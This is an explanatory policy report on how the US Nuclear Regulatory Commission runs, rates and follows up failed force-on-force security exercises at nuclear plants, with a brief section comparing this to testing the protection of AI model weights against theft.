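# Regulatory consequences of failed force-on-force exercises at nuclear plants, and what they suggest for AI developers

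## What a force-on-force exercise tests and what counts as failure

A force-on-force exercise is a mock attack on a nuclear site, using simulated weapons, that tests whether the site's guards can stop an attacker with defined capabilities. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power plants, has run these exercises regularly since 1991. The companies that hold NRC licences, known as licensees, provide their own guards. Because those guards answer to a private company, the government needs a way to check whether they could hold off an attack. The NRC regards the exercises as the most realistic evaluation short of a real attack.

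### The attacker a plant must defeat

No guard force can prepare for every conceivable assault, so the NRC defines in advance the attacker that guards must defend against. This attacker, called the design basis threat, has been in NRC regulations since 1979. It comes in two versions. Power plants must defend against radiological sabotage, meaning deliberate damage that could release radiation. Two fuel factories that handle highly enriched uranium must also defend against theft.

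The public description of the attackers, in the *Purpose and scope* section of the Code of Federal Regulations' rules on physical protection, is fairly detailed. They have military training, are willing to kill or be killed, and know enough about the plant to pick out the equipment that matters. They may come as one group or several, openly or by stealth. They carry silenced automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents, and may use vehicles on land or water. An insider may help them by passing on information, or by disabling alarms and joining the fight. The threat also includes vehicle bombs and cyber attacks.

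The public regulation does not specify how many attackers a plant must defeat or how large a bomb; the NRC keeps those details in a non-public version. The public list also omits attack from the air. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) notes that the NRC never required defences against jets or drones. He was writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the agency. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, answers part of this in *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*. It says that plants must have procedures for responding to an aircraft threat, and that NRC analysis found the areas housing the reactor and used fuel would withstand a wide-body airliner. Doing well in an exercise shows that a plant can handle a specified ground attack, but not whether it could handle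 stronger attackers or an attack from the air.

### How an exercise ran up to 2025

According to the NRC's February 2026 description, each inspection involved two weeks on site, separated by a two-week gap. During the first, called planning week, inspectors toured the plant and studied its protective strategy, the licensee's plan for where guards stand and how they respond. They also held tabletop drills, in which participants talk through a series of attacks over a model of the site. The inspectors then wrote scenarios to target suspected weaknesses, with help from active-duty advisers from US Special Operations Command.

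The mock adversary force, the team that plays the attackers, developed each scenario into a detailed mission narrative, which the inspectors approved. Between the two weeks, the attackers rehearsed while the licensee prepared the event plan and the assignments for the controllers, who referee the exercise. The licensee could object to parts of a scenario that it thought were unrealistic, too vague or beyond the design basis threat.

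The mock fighting took place in the second week. Both sides used simulated explosives and blank-firing weapons fitted with laser equipment that registers hits. The attackers tried to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool, and the guards tried to stop them. A second, complete guard force continued to protect the plant during the exercise. Afterwards the licensee critiqued its own performance. The inspectors judged both the fight and the critique, and checked that the licensee had entered any weaknesses into its system for tracking and fixing problems.

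In 2025 each inspection included two exercises. The NRC cut the number to one in January 2026, although its staff thought two gave a better picture. A single exercise may end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only one narrow line of attack, according to *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper the agency's executive director for operations sent to the commissioners.

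Two features of this design affect what can be concluded from a result. First, the plant knows the date. The NRC (2013) gave safety and logistics as the reasons, along with the need to roster two sets of guards. Surprise therefore cannot explain a loss, and a win shows how a prepared shift performs on a day it expected an exercise. Second, the industry supplies the attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute manages one team, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage another. This creates a conflict of interest, which the NRC has tried to contain by writing the scenarios itself, providing standardised laser equipment and having inspectors and military advisers monitor the attackers' preparation. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, the attackers also train to NRC standards. Before September 2001, plant operators had often used guards from their own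 sites as attackers, with inconsistent results.

### Target sets and the outcomes of an exercise

The attackers win by disabling a target set, which is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose complete loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose spent fuel. Getting over the fence, or even reaching the reactor building, does not count as a win.

Suppose a plant has three pumps that can cool the reactor, two electric and one driven by a diesel engine, and any one of them is enough. The core is in danger only if all three stop, so the three pumps together form a target set. If both electric pumps draw their power from one switchboard, then the switchboard and the diesel pump form another target set. An intelligent attacker may well prefer this second set because it has only two elements. Real plants have to work out their own target sets, and an exercise tests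 the defence of the one chosen for the scenario.

Until the end of 2025 the NRC sorted exercises into four outcomes. The table applies them to the three pumps.

| Outcome | What happened | At the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out their strategy and protected the target set | All three pumps survive |
| Marginal (until the end of 2025) | The attackers disabled part of the target set, but the guards prevented the loss of all of it | One or two pumps are lost |
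| Ineffective | The attackers disabled every element of the target set | All three pumps are lost |
| Indeterminate | Something went wrong in the exercise and nobody could reliably judge the result | Controllers lose track of who shot whom at the last pump |

The definition of an ineffective, or failed, exercise used to be less precise. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 described it as one in which the licensee did not show that it could effectively carry out its protective strategy under its approved plans and the NRC's requirements. The loss of every component is the test in the NRC's staff manual for rating failures, the *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), whose current version took effect on 1 January 2026. That threshold is hard for the attackers to meet. They could breach the fence, "kill"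 some guards and wreck two of the three pumps without the exercise counting as a failure.

The same manual no longer has the marginal category that the NRC added in 2012. Under the new definitions, an exercise in which a plant loses two of three pumps is not ineffective, so inspectors would presumably record it as effective and deal separately with any shortcomings they saw. The loss of the category matters because a regulator would want to see near misses in its statistics. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records an April 2026 decision in which the commissioners approved replacing the remaining labels with a less judgmental way of describing outcomes, and later moving to exercises run by the plants themselves.

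An exercise can be indeterminate even when the guards win. If they defeat the attackers with tactics that are not in the site's strategy and that contradict their training, the inspectors may decline to call the result effective. The NRC wants to know whether the plant's strategy works, and a lucky improvisation by one shift is poor evidence of how the next shift would do. Failures by the controllers can also make an exercise indeterminate.

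The NRC may also change what plants must prevent. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule open for comment until 27 July, would replace the goal of preventing core damage and spent fuel sabotage with that of preventing a radiation release above set doses. Licensees that chose the new approach would look for "achievable" target sets, meaning those that the design basis threat could actually disable, that nobody could restore in time, and whose loss would irreversibly lead to a release above the limit. Lyman objects that terrorists could then cause a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 without the NRC regarding it as radiological sabotage. The NRC replies, in effect, that existing plants would comply by continuing to prevent core damage and would not have to change anything. It expects the alternatives to suit mainly new reactor designs with built-in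 safety and security features, so the disagreement matters most for plants that have not been built yet.

### Section 170D and the secrecy of results

The exercises are written into statute because the NRC once tried to end them. By Lyman's account, mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, and the agency closed the programme that summer under industry pressure. It reopened the programme after dissenting staff went to the press, but was preparing to let plants test themselves when the 11 September 2001 attacks made weaker security politically unpopular. The NRC then suspended exercises until February 2003. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* explains that guards were already at their highest level of alert and that exercises would have distracted them. A redesigned programme began in November 2004,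 with a tougher mock attacker and a visit to each plant every three years instead of roughly every eight.

Congress made the three-year cycle compulsory in August 2005, when it added section 170D to the Atomic Energy Act, the main federal law on civilian nuclear power. The U.S. Code requires the NRC to evaluate security at least once every three years at the classes of facility it considers appropriate, with evaluations that include force-on-force exercises. The exercises must simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable", and the NRC must mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. It may suspend an evaluation that would compromise security during a period of heightened threat. Each year the NRC must report the results and any relevant corrective action to one Senate and one House committee, in classified and unclassified forms.

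After a failed exercise, section 170D requires the NRC to ensure that the licensee corrects "those material defects in performance" that impair the guards' ability to defend against the design basis threat. The section does not define a material defect, set a deadline for correcting one, require a second exercise to check the correction, or set a penalty. The NRC may choose how to get the defect corrected. It can cite violations, impose fines and issue orders under its general enforcement powers, but section 170D does not require it to use them when a plant fails an exercise.

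Outsiders can see only part of how the NRC carries out this duty. The inspection procedure for the exercises is not public, and details of the inspections are Safeguards Information, a category that the Atomic Energy Act protects from disclosure. The manual that defines failure was also restricted until September 2025. The public version of the NRC's report to Congress gives totals, such as two ineffective exercises out of 33 in 2025, but does not name the plants. Congress receives the particulars in a non-public enclosure. When a plant has a security finding more serious than the lowest grade, the NRC publishes that fact but withholds the details.

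Keeping these details secret makes sense because an attacker could exploit a published weakness until the plant fixed it. But it also prevents anyone outside a small circle from knowing why a particular plant failed, how hard its scenario was, or whether the repair worked. A low count of failures could mean strong guards or easy scenarios, and outsiders cannot tell which from the public figures. Claims about how well the system works therefore rest largely on the NRC's rules, its totals and its own account of itself.

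### Model weights

Developers of artificial intelligence also have something others might want to steal: their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Training a leading model takes enormous computing resources, but copying the finished weights takes little more than access and a way to move a large file. Anyone with a copy and fairly ordinary software can run the model without the developer's monitoring or usage limits, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Because the original stays in place, the developer may not notice the theft, and it has no reliable way to get the copy back. In this respect, stealing weights is more like stealing nuclear material than sabotaging a reactor. A government might want to test the protection of weights for much the same reason that the NRC tests guards: a private company pays for the security, but much of the harm from a breach could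 fall on other people. An authorised attempt to reach or copy the weights, ordered or run by a government, would test whether the defences in the company's written security plan actually stop a capable intruder.

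## Temporary protections put in place after a failure

When mock attackers win an exercise, they have found a route that real attackers could use immediately. Rewriting a protective strategy or building a new barrier takes time, so in the meantime the licensee uses compensatory measures, which are temporary protections such as an extra armed guard. In its report to Congress for 2025, the NRC describes a prompt review of any significant deficiency, followed "when appropriate" by compensatory measures while the licensee works on the long-term correction.

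Plants probably need temporary protections more often than they lose exercises. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2024 lists ten findings from force-on-force inspections at power plants, although no exercise that year was ineffective. A finding is a performance failure that the NRC judges to be more than minor, and a plant can receive one even if its guards win the exercise.

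### From the critique to the corrective action programme

The response starts with a documented critique, which Appendix B to the NRC's physical protection rules, reproduced by FindLaw, requires after every drill and force-on-force exercise. The participants must identify failures in "performance, plans, equipment or strategies". The remedy depends on which of these failed. The plant can retrain or replace a guard who froze, or hand out another radio if one failed. But if every guard followed the strategy exactly and the attackers still won, the other shifts would probably lose too, because they follow the same strategy.

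Appendix B mainly covers the annual exercises that plants run themselves, but a plant may count the NRC's three-yearly exercise towards that requirement for the guards who take part. In an NRC exercise, the inspectors also judge the critique, so a licensee that blames the wrong cause for a failure can be faulted for its critique as well.

Next the licensee chooses a measure and puts it into effect, sometimes without waiting for permission. Under 10 CFR 73.55, the NRC's rule on physical protection at power reactors, licensees need not submit their security procedures for approval, although the NRC may inspect them. A licensee can therefore add a new guard post to its procedures and staff it that evening, and inspectors review it afterward.

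The licensee also enters the failure into its corrective action programme, the plant's system for tracking and fixing problems. Paragraph (b)(10) of 73.55 requires licensees to use this programme to "track, trend, correct and prevent recurrence of failures and deficiencies" in physical protection. Appendix B adds that the corrections must be "timely", but doesn't give a number of days. Many people at a plant can read the programme's records, so the licensee must leave Safeguards Information out of them and keep the sensitive details in a protected file.

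### Whether the rule on compensatory measures covers a failed strategy

Paragraph (o) of 73.55, the rule on compensatory measures, requires the licensee to identify measures that compensate for "degraded or inoperable equipment, systems, and components". These measures must provide protection equivalent to what the equipment provided when it worked, and the licensee must put them in place within the time limits in its security plans.

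This works well for a broken camera, because an officer watching the same stretch of fence is an equivalent substitute. Other parts of 73.55 work the same way. If a metal detector is out of service, guards must search people by hand. If someone may have copied a key, the licensee must take compensatory measures and keep them in place until it has dealt with the compromise.

Paragraph (o) applies directly only when the critique traces the loss to equipment. A failed strategy counts as one of the "systems" it covers only if the word is stretched, and the test of equivalence would then make little sense. The strategy has not degraded, so protection equivalent to what it gave before the exercise would be the same protection that just failed.

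More general duties cover this case. Paragraph (b)(3)(i) requires the licensee to maintain "at all times" the capabilities to detect, assess, interdict and neutralise attackers up to the design basis threat. Paragraph (k)(1) requires it to have enough trained and equipped people to do so, also at all times. Neither allows a grace period after a lost exercise. A licensee that learns its strategy does not stop the design basis threat therefore cannot wait for a redesign. It has to restore the capability sooner, and a temporary measure is usually the only quick way. Under section 170D, the NRC must ensure that licensees correct material defects.

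After a strategic failure, the licensee must still put temporary protections in place, but the requirement is looser than the one for a broken camera. Section 73.55 does not set a clear benchmark for how strong those protections must be, and the time limits in the security plan may not apply. Much depends on the judgment of the licensee and the inspectors.

The security rule the NRC proposed in June 2026 would leave this gap open, since it keeps paragraph (o) almost word for word. A new provision on maintenance and testing would require licensees to resolve "identified vulnerabilities and deficiencies", but it covers corrective action, not the days before that action. The proposal would extend compensatory measures to people in one situation, by requiring plants that chose to rely on police or other off-site forces to plan for those forces being weakened or absent.

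### Kinds of measure and how quickly they must start

The details of actual measures are secret, but the NRC has given general examples. In a letter to a Senate committee, which the trade publication RadWaste Monitor reported on in 2016, the agency listed extra armed personnel and additional physical or cyber security measures.

A longer list comes from the years after September 2001, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered changes at every plant because the threat had grown, whether or not a plant had failed an exercise. The NRC titled its February 2002 order "Interim Compensatory Measures". According to its *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), the post-2001 orders led to more patrols, larger guard forces, additional posts and barriers, vehicle checks farther from the plant and tighter control over who could enter. A plant could also use most of these measures after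 a failed exercise. Patrols can start within the hour, but barriers can take much longer because installing them may require a crane.

A plant can add guards quickly only if it already employs them. Under Appendix B, no one may perform security duties until they have met the training and qualification requirements, and guards who would respond to an attack must first complete at least 40 hours of on-the-job training. The additional officer on the first night therefore has to come from another shift. The licensee also cannot freely reassign its armed responders, the guards whose job is to fight off an attack. It must keep at least ten of them available inside the protected area, or more if its security plan sets a higher number, and may not give them duties that would interfere with their response.

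No public rule sets a deadline in hours. Power Magazine, reporting on the 2014 inspections, wrote that whenever inspectors identify a security finding, the NRC ensures that the licensee corrects it immediately or puts compensatory measures in place. RadWaste Monitor similarly wrote that inspectors ensure the licensee enacts the measures. That implies that inspectors check the measures, but it does not establish that they stay on site until every measure is working, and the NRC does not claim this in its report for 2025.

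Responsibility for follow-up has not always been clear within the NRC. Headquarters teams run the exercises, while regional inspectors have traditionally handled most other security inspections. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Force-on-Force Inspection Program* (2009) found that staff lacked clear direction on which group should develop findings and follow them up. Headquarters and regional staff settled the matter at a meeting in May 2009, and managers agreed to clarify the guidance. The audit concluded that the disagreements had not compromised the inspections. However, a temporary measure may remain in place after the inspection team leaves, so someone has to check later that it is still being followed, for example that an extra guard is still posted after a month.

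### An invented failure in its first days

In the invented plant, two electric cooling pumps share a switchboard, and a third pump runs on diesel. On a Tuesday evening, the mock attackers "destroyed" the switchboard and then the diesel pump, which completed the target set. The strategy depended on a guard reaching a position covering the diesel pump room two and a half minutes after the first alarm. The attackers needed three minutes to reach the room. The guard took three minutes and forty seconds, and by then the pump was lost.

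The plant's real guard force has been at its posts throughout. Before midnight, the security manager calls in a qualified officer from another shift and stations her at the pump room door with a weapon and a radio.

The participants hold the critique on Wednesday morning. Three colleagues run the same route as the guard, and none of them finishes in under three and a half minutes, which suggests that the guard was not unusually slow. A temporary fence that contractors put up during maintenance work has blocked the path that the strategy assumed. The plan was therefore wrong about the site, but no security equipment has broken and no guard has disobeyed an instruction, so paragraph (o) does not apply in any straightforward way.

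The contractors still need their fence for some weeks, so the licensee decides to put a heavy barrier on the attackers' route, which its engineers expect to delay them by another minute. The attackers would then need four minutes and the guard three minutes and forty seconds, a margin of twenty seconds. Before anyone installs the barrier, the operations staff check that they could still reach the diesel pump in an emergency, because blocking their access would help the attackers.

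On Wednesday afternoon the inspectors check the new post. They review the officer's qualification records, her written orders and what she can see from the door. They also test her radio and ask who will stand there on Sunday night. The barrier goes in on Thursday, but the licensee still keeps the post because twenty seconds is a thin margin.

The licensee also opens an entry in the corrective action programme. The entry records only that a response time exceeded its planned value and that an interim post is in place. The location and timings stay in the protected file. Someone now has to find out why contractors could build a fence across a guard's route without anyone consulting the security department. This matters more than the fence itself, because the next contractor could do the same thing elsewhere. The inspectors leave on Friday, and the reactor has been at full power all week.

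### Why the reactor keeps running

Nothing in 73.55 requires a licensee to shut down its reactor after losing an exercise, although the NRC can order a shutdown. Posting an armed officer at the right door may reduce the danger within the hour, while a shutdown reduces it gradually because the fuel still produces heat and needs cooling after the chain reaction ends. The spent fuel pool also remains a target whether or not the reactor is running.

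Leaving the plant running makes sense only if the temporary measure works immediately. That is plausible for a guard post or a locked gate but much less so for a new strategy that every shift has to learn, which is why the first measures tend to be simple additions to the existing defence.

Inspectors must also be able to check the temporary protection on the spot. At the hypothetical plant, they can see the officer, measure the barrier and time a guard's run in an afternoon without special equipment.

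Finally, the plant must be defended throughout the exercise. Its normal guard force stays on duty, so "killing" every guard in the mock fight does not remove any real guards from duty. The guards on duty may perform better than the ones who lost, which helps if the cause was poor performance. But if the strategy was at fault, they rely on the same faulty strategy during the exercise and afterwards, until the licensee makes a change.

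### Measures without a mock attack of their own

The inspectors at the invented plant could not find out whether one officer would hold off several attackers long enough for help to arrive. That depends on how people behave in a fight, and only another mock attack would come close to testing it. Neither 73.55 nor Appendix B requires a mock attack to test a compensatory measure. Licensees must test security equipment after a repair, before returning it to service, and must test intrusion alarms at least every seven days while they are in use. These tests show that a device works, but they don't show whether the defence as a whole would defeat an attack.

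A plant's own training may fill part of the gap. Each member of a shift with a role in the response must take part in a tactical drill every quarter and a force-on-force exercise every year, so a measure that lasts for months could be tested incidentally in one of them. But Appendix B also limits the number of defenders in these drills and exercises to the number of armed guards in the security plans. This stops a plant from improving its results by adding people, but it also excludes temporary guards beyond that number unless the licensee revises its plans. Temporary measures would have fewer chances to be tested under the NRC's June 2026 proposal, which would reduce the drills from four a year to two and require each guard to take part in a force-on-force exercise only once every three years, though each plant would still hold at least one full exercise a year.

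Testing a temporary measure with a mock attack may be impractical. The Inspector General's auditors reported that the NRC gave plants eight to twelve weeks' notice of a force-on-force inspection. With that much lead time, the permanent repair might be finished before the temporary one could be tested. For a measure that will be in place for two weeks, a careful inspection is probably a reasonable substitute.

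The argument weakens as the measure gets older, and temporary measures can last a long time. In 2002 and 2003 the NRC used confirmatory action letters, which record what a licensee has agreed to do, to document compensatory measures at research and other non-power reactors holding a middle category of nuclear material. The agency did not develop additional security rules for that category at the time, and proposed them only in June 2026. Under that proposal, these licensees could not use compensatory measures in place of timely repair. The proposed rule for power reactors has no matching sentence in its paragraph on compensatory measures.

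## How the NRC rates a failed exercise

After a failed exercise, the NRC decides how serious the failure was while the licensee posts extra guards and looks for the cause. At power plants, the NRC uses four colours: Green for very low security significance, White for low to moderate, Yellow for substantial and Red for high. According to the NRC, a Green security finding needs no further regulatory action once the licensee has corrected the deficiency, but the other colours bring extra oversight. Under the process that took effect on 1 January 2026, an ineffective exercise is automatically rated Green.

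### From the outcome to a colour

The NRC rates failed exercises using the force-on-force significance determination process, which is Part II of the security appendix to its manual chapter on rating findings. The process starts when inspectors identify a performance deficiency, meaning that the licensee failed to meet a requirement or one of its own standards and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. If the deficiency is more than minor, its rating depends on how the exercise ended.

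After an ineffective exercise, the inspectors record a Green finding. They do not have to consider how long the weakness had existed, how easily a real attacker could have discovered it, or whether the mock attackers barely won or met almost no resistance. The NRC also returns to run a new exercise, but this does not change the finding's colour.

Inspectors use the baseline security process to rate deficiencies found in an indeterminate exercise or in one that the guards won. This process is in Part I of the same appendix and covers most of a plant's physical security. Its ratings can go as high as Yellow.

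The automatic Green applies only to the failure itself. Inspectors use the baseline process for problems unrelated to the guards' performance, such as a licensee leaving a pump out of its target sets, even if they discover them during a failed exercise. In 2025 they recorded five findings in force-on-force inspections at power plants, but only two exercises were ineffective, so some findings probably concerned other problems.

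Managers in the NRC's security office may also "exercise discretion to further evaluate" a flaw in a protective strategy that the process does not capture properly. In a 2019 draft of the process, the NRC also said that managers who confirmed such a flaw would decide on the appropriate level of oversight. The version that took effect in 2026 omits this, so it is unclear what managers could do after the further evaluation.

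### The baseline process since July 2026

The current rules are in the NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026), which took effect on 9 July. Inspectors use separate flowcharts for missing nuclear material, unsecured Safeguards Information, and unattended openings, such as a pipe or tunnel that runs under the security fence. They use two tables for nearly everything else.

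Inspectors use the first table to rate the impact on the plant's protection as low, medium or high. A previously unknown weakness that exposes only part of a target set has a low impact. If it exposes the complete target set but the guards could still respond, the impact is medium. If the guards' strategy could not prevent the loss of the complete set, the impact is high. When more than one description fits, inspectors choose the highest. A deficiency below "low" is minor and does not become a finding.

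The second table rates how easily an attacker could find and use the weakness, from Level I to Level III. For a flaw built into the plant's procedures or training, the level depends partly on time: less than 30 days is Level I, 30 days to a year is Level II, and more than a year is Level III. It also depends on who could notice the flaw. A weakness recorded only in protected documents is Level I, one that people with access to the site could identify is Level II, and one that the public could identify is Level III. Inspectors average the levels that apply, round halves up, and then read the colour from a grid.

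| Impact | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Green | Green | Green |
| Medium | Green | Green | White |
| High | Green | White | Yellow |

In one of the NRC's examples, an entire shift of officers had worked for 60 days without completing required training and lacked skills the protective strategy depended on. The impact is high and the duration is Level II, so the finding is White. If the same problem had lasted more than a year, the finding would have been Yellow.

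The grid has no Red, and inspectors may not combine several deficiencies into one more serious finding. For rare cases that the grid fits poorly, they can use Appendix M, a separate procedure based on qualitative judgment. The NRC expects these cases to include "significant and substantive failures" to implement a strategy that can defeat the design basis threat. A badly lost exercise seems to fit that description, but the force-on-force process results in Green without sending inspectors to Appendix M.

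The NRC rewrote the baseline process because its staff had spent too much effort debating the colour ratings of findings. The NRC's *Recommended Revisions to the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2025) describes two cases from 2022. In one, a member of the public walked into a plant's protected area through an unlocked door, and the guards detected the intruder immediately. Staff disagreed about whether the guidance led to a White or Green rating. In the other, a vehicle bomb could have bypassed a barrier formed by natural terrain, and the NRC initially rated the finding White. The NRC eventually rated both findings Green, after more work than the staff thought the result justified.

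The staff tested the new method on 35 earlier findings, and it gave 33 of them the same colour as the old method. The other two were at plants where the backup power for security systems had been out of order for more than a year. At one plant, the outside power supply failed and the security systems lost power for several hours, so the old method rated the finding Yellow. At the other, an inspector found the defect before the outside power failed, so the old method rated it Green. The new method rates both White because the rating no longer depends on whether the power failed.

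This seems fair, since the second plant was simply luckier. Under the baseline process, the NRC rates a weakness the same whether or not anything has yet gone wrong because of it. It does the opposite under the force-on-force process, where the rating of a lost exercise depends only on the outcome, not on the weakness behind the loss.

The July revision also changed what counts as a finding. The NRC staff had told the commissioners that raising the threshold for "more than minor" would require re-evaluating which security problems were Green. Some problems that inspectors would once have recorded as Green may therefore no longer appear in the statistics.

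### Why losing a whole target set rates as Green

Rating the loss of a complete target set Green, or very low significance, is strange, especially when lesser lapses can rate higher. Suppose an employee leaves the booklet listing a plant's target sets on a desk for two hours, in an unlocked building on company land but outside the protected area. The baseline process rates this White, which is more serious than Green, because a casual observer could have picked up the booklet and it was left out for more than an hour. If mock attackers destroy everything in one of the listed target sets, the finding is Green.

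The colour of a finding can also depend on how the NRC discovers the weakness. At the invented plant, a contractors' fence kept a guard from reaching the diesel pump in time. Suppose an inspector had noticed the fence during a routine visit, three weeks after it went up, and had concluded that the guards could not save the target set. The impact would be high. Three weeks rates Level I for duration, but the fence's visibility to anyone with access to the site rates Level II. The average of 1.5 rounds up to Level II, and the finding would be White.

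The inspector might instead decide that the deficiency was that no rule required contractors to consult the security department. If the plant had gone two years without such a rule, the duration would be Level III, the average of 2.5 would round up to Level III, and the finding would be Yellow. But if the NRC learns about the fence because the mock attackers win the exercise, it rates the loss Green.

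Neither the force-on-force process nor the NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026) explains why, although the latter sets out the reasoning behind the other security ratings. The clearest explanation comes from a proposal to go further, in which King recommended in February 2026 that an ineffective exercise should no longer count as a finding on its own. King argued that simulations and time-outs can skew the guards' performance, and that the labels "effective" and "ineffective" had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. Industry representatives agreed, saying that oversight should focus on improving protective strategies instead of on passing or failing. The staff acknowledged that people might see the change as making licensees less accountable.

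Another reason is that security risk is hard to measure. When a safety system fails, the NRC can estimate how much the failure raises the yearly frequency of core damage. A similar calculation for an attack would multiply the number of attacks expected each year by the chance that the guards lose. An exercise provides some evidence about the guards, but none about how often attacks will happen. The NRC's 2025 paper on the baseline process explains that the agency has no realistic figure for the frequency of attacks, and that assuming an attack is certain would be inaccurate and overly conservative. Under that assumption, almost any lost exercise would appear to put the plant at imminent risk of a meltdown.

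The mock attackers also have an advantage that real ones might lack, because inspectors who have toured the plant write their scenario. In a February 2026 background paper, the NRC noted that exercises still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in security plans and other documents. If the inspectors could not find a weakness on paper, outsiders might struggle to find it too. Under the baseline process, that difficulty would count in the plant's favour, and even a high-impact weakness is rated Green at Level I.

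These are good reasons not to treat every loss as a disaster, but they don't justify giving every loss the same rating. Inspectors can already class a badly skewed exercise as indeterminate, so most of the exercises they call ineffective should be losses they consider genuine. Although some weaknesses are hard to discover, others are easy to see. The NRC built the baseline process to make these distinctions without needing to know how often attacks happen. It could use the same two tables to rate whatever caused the loss, and a brief or well-hidden problem would still get a Green.

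### How the process changed from 2000 to 2025

The NRC issued its first process for rating security findings in April 2000 and replaced it less than a year later. According to the revision history in the NRC's *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026), the original was "incompatible with assessing the significance of inspection findings". The revision history does not explain why, but the reason may have been the same difficulty with probabilities that the staff described in 2025.

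In February 2001 the NRC introduced an interim version of the process that the commissioners had approved. In March it corrected the first line of the flowchart, which had "green" instead of "white", and in August it added definitions. In July 2005, after regular exercises had resumed, the agency revised the process again and issued a separate one for force-on-force exercises.

The NRC has revised the force-on-force process three times since then. In 2012 it added the marginal category and improved the "screening tools" for failed exercises. In 2014 it revised the whole document to reflect changes in the programme. The number of exercises in each inspection fell from three to two that year, according to the NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). In September 2025 the NRC rewrote the process for inspections with a single exercise.

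Before 2026, a failed exercise could probably rate White or higher. The public record does not prove this, because the NRC restricted access to the 2005, 2012 and 2014 versions. But the NRC would have had little use for better tools to screen failures in 2012 if every failure received the same colour. The 2019 draft also suggests that ratings had varied. It made ineffective exercises automatically Green, but still told inspectors returning to a plant to consider the final rating of the earlier findings. That instruction would have been more useful when ratings varied, and the NRC removed it from the 2025 version.

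From 1 January 2026 at the latest, an ineffective exercise could no longer be rated above Green. In practice, higher ratings may have ended much earlier, since no ineffective exercise from 2018 onwards was rated above Green. Without the older text, outsiders cannot tell whether the rules already capped the rating in those years or whether inspectors graded each failure and always arrived at Green. Most of the delay between the draft and the final version came from waiting for the commissioners. The staff sent them the single-exercise programme in May 2019, and they approved it five years later.

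### Ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025

The NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises from 2018 through 2025 and rated all of them Green. There was one each in 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023, two each in 2022 and 2025, and none in 2020 or 2024. The 2020 figure may not be comparable with the others, because the NRC introduced a modified inspection during the pandemic to limit exposure to the virus.

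In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 force-on-force inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel factory. It planned two exercises for each, or 36 in all, but cancelled two because of bad weather and one because government funding lapsed. Of the remaining 33, it rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective.

| What is counted in 2025 | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective exercises | 2 of 33 exercises | 6% |
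| Exercises in which the attackers disabled at least part of the target set | 3 of 33 exercises | 9% |
| Inspections with a loss, if the two losses were at different sites | 2 of 18 inspections | 11% |
| Inspections with a loss, if both were at the same site | 1 of 18 inspections | 6% |

The NRC did not specify in its public report whether the two losses happened at the same site. If they happened at different sites, about one site in nine lost an exercise, nearly twice the 6% loss rate per exercise. The rate per inspection is probably more useful for estimating how many plants have a weakness, because a plant that wins one exercise and loses another still has a route that attackers can use. The rate per exercise better measures how often the guards win a particular fight.

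The difference also affects comparisons with later years. Suppose each exercise independently has a 6% chance of ending in a loss. An inspection with two exercises would then reveal at least one loss about 12% of the time, compared with 6% for an inspection with one exercise. When the NRC moved to a single exercise in January 2026, it could therefore expect to record about half as many failures even if every plant's defences stayed the same.

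The numbers are too small to show a trend. Even if the exercises were a random sample, two losses in 33 would be consistent with an underlying failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 20%. The NRC accurately describes the yearly count as stable, but the failure rate could improve or worsen considerably while the count stayed between zero and two.

The NRC withholds the details of security findings, so the public can't distinguish a failed exercise from any other Green finding, such as one for a protected document left on a desk for 50 minutes.

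### Whether the force-on-force process is still in force

The NRC's manual still included the force-on-force process at the end of August 2026, but the agency had probably stopped using it to rate new losses.

The confusion comes from several documents that the NRC issued that summer. The security appendix of 9 July, which introduces the individual processes, describes only Parts I, III and IV. The technical basis issued the same day states that the appendix has only these three parts, although the NRC's paper of October 2025 had counted four. Neither July document mentions Part II, the force-on-force process. But the manual's table of contents, which the NRC (2026) updated on 28 August, still lists Part II, dated 24 September 2025.

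The table of contents is better evidence of the formal position than the introduction, because its purpose is to show which documents are current. Leaving a document out of an introduction does not withdraw it. The NRC's note on the July revision of the appendix mentions changes to the screening of minor problems, but not the removal of Part II. The appendix also still names the office that hears appeals against force-on-force ratings, which would be unnecessary if the NRC had deliberately abolished those ratings.

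The NRC may no longer have any findings to rate under Part II. In April 2026 the commissioners approved the staff's proposed revisions to the programme, as Safford recorded. The staff had proposed that a lost exercise should no longer be a finding in itself. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-026* (2026) introduced a new inspection procedure for force-on-force exercises on 5 June, and by July the agency had retired the old one. Most of the related changes to reactor oversight took effect on 1 July. A plant that lost an exercise after that date would therefore probably not receive even a Green finding for the loss alone. The NRC has not confirmed this publicly. Its summary of the new procedure covers the licensee's larger role in writing scenarios and a new scoring method, but not the rating of losses.

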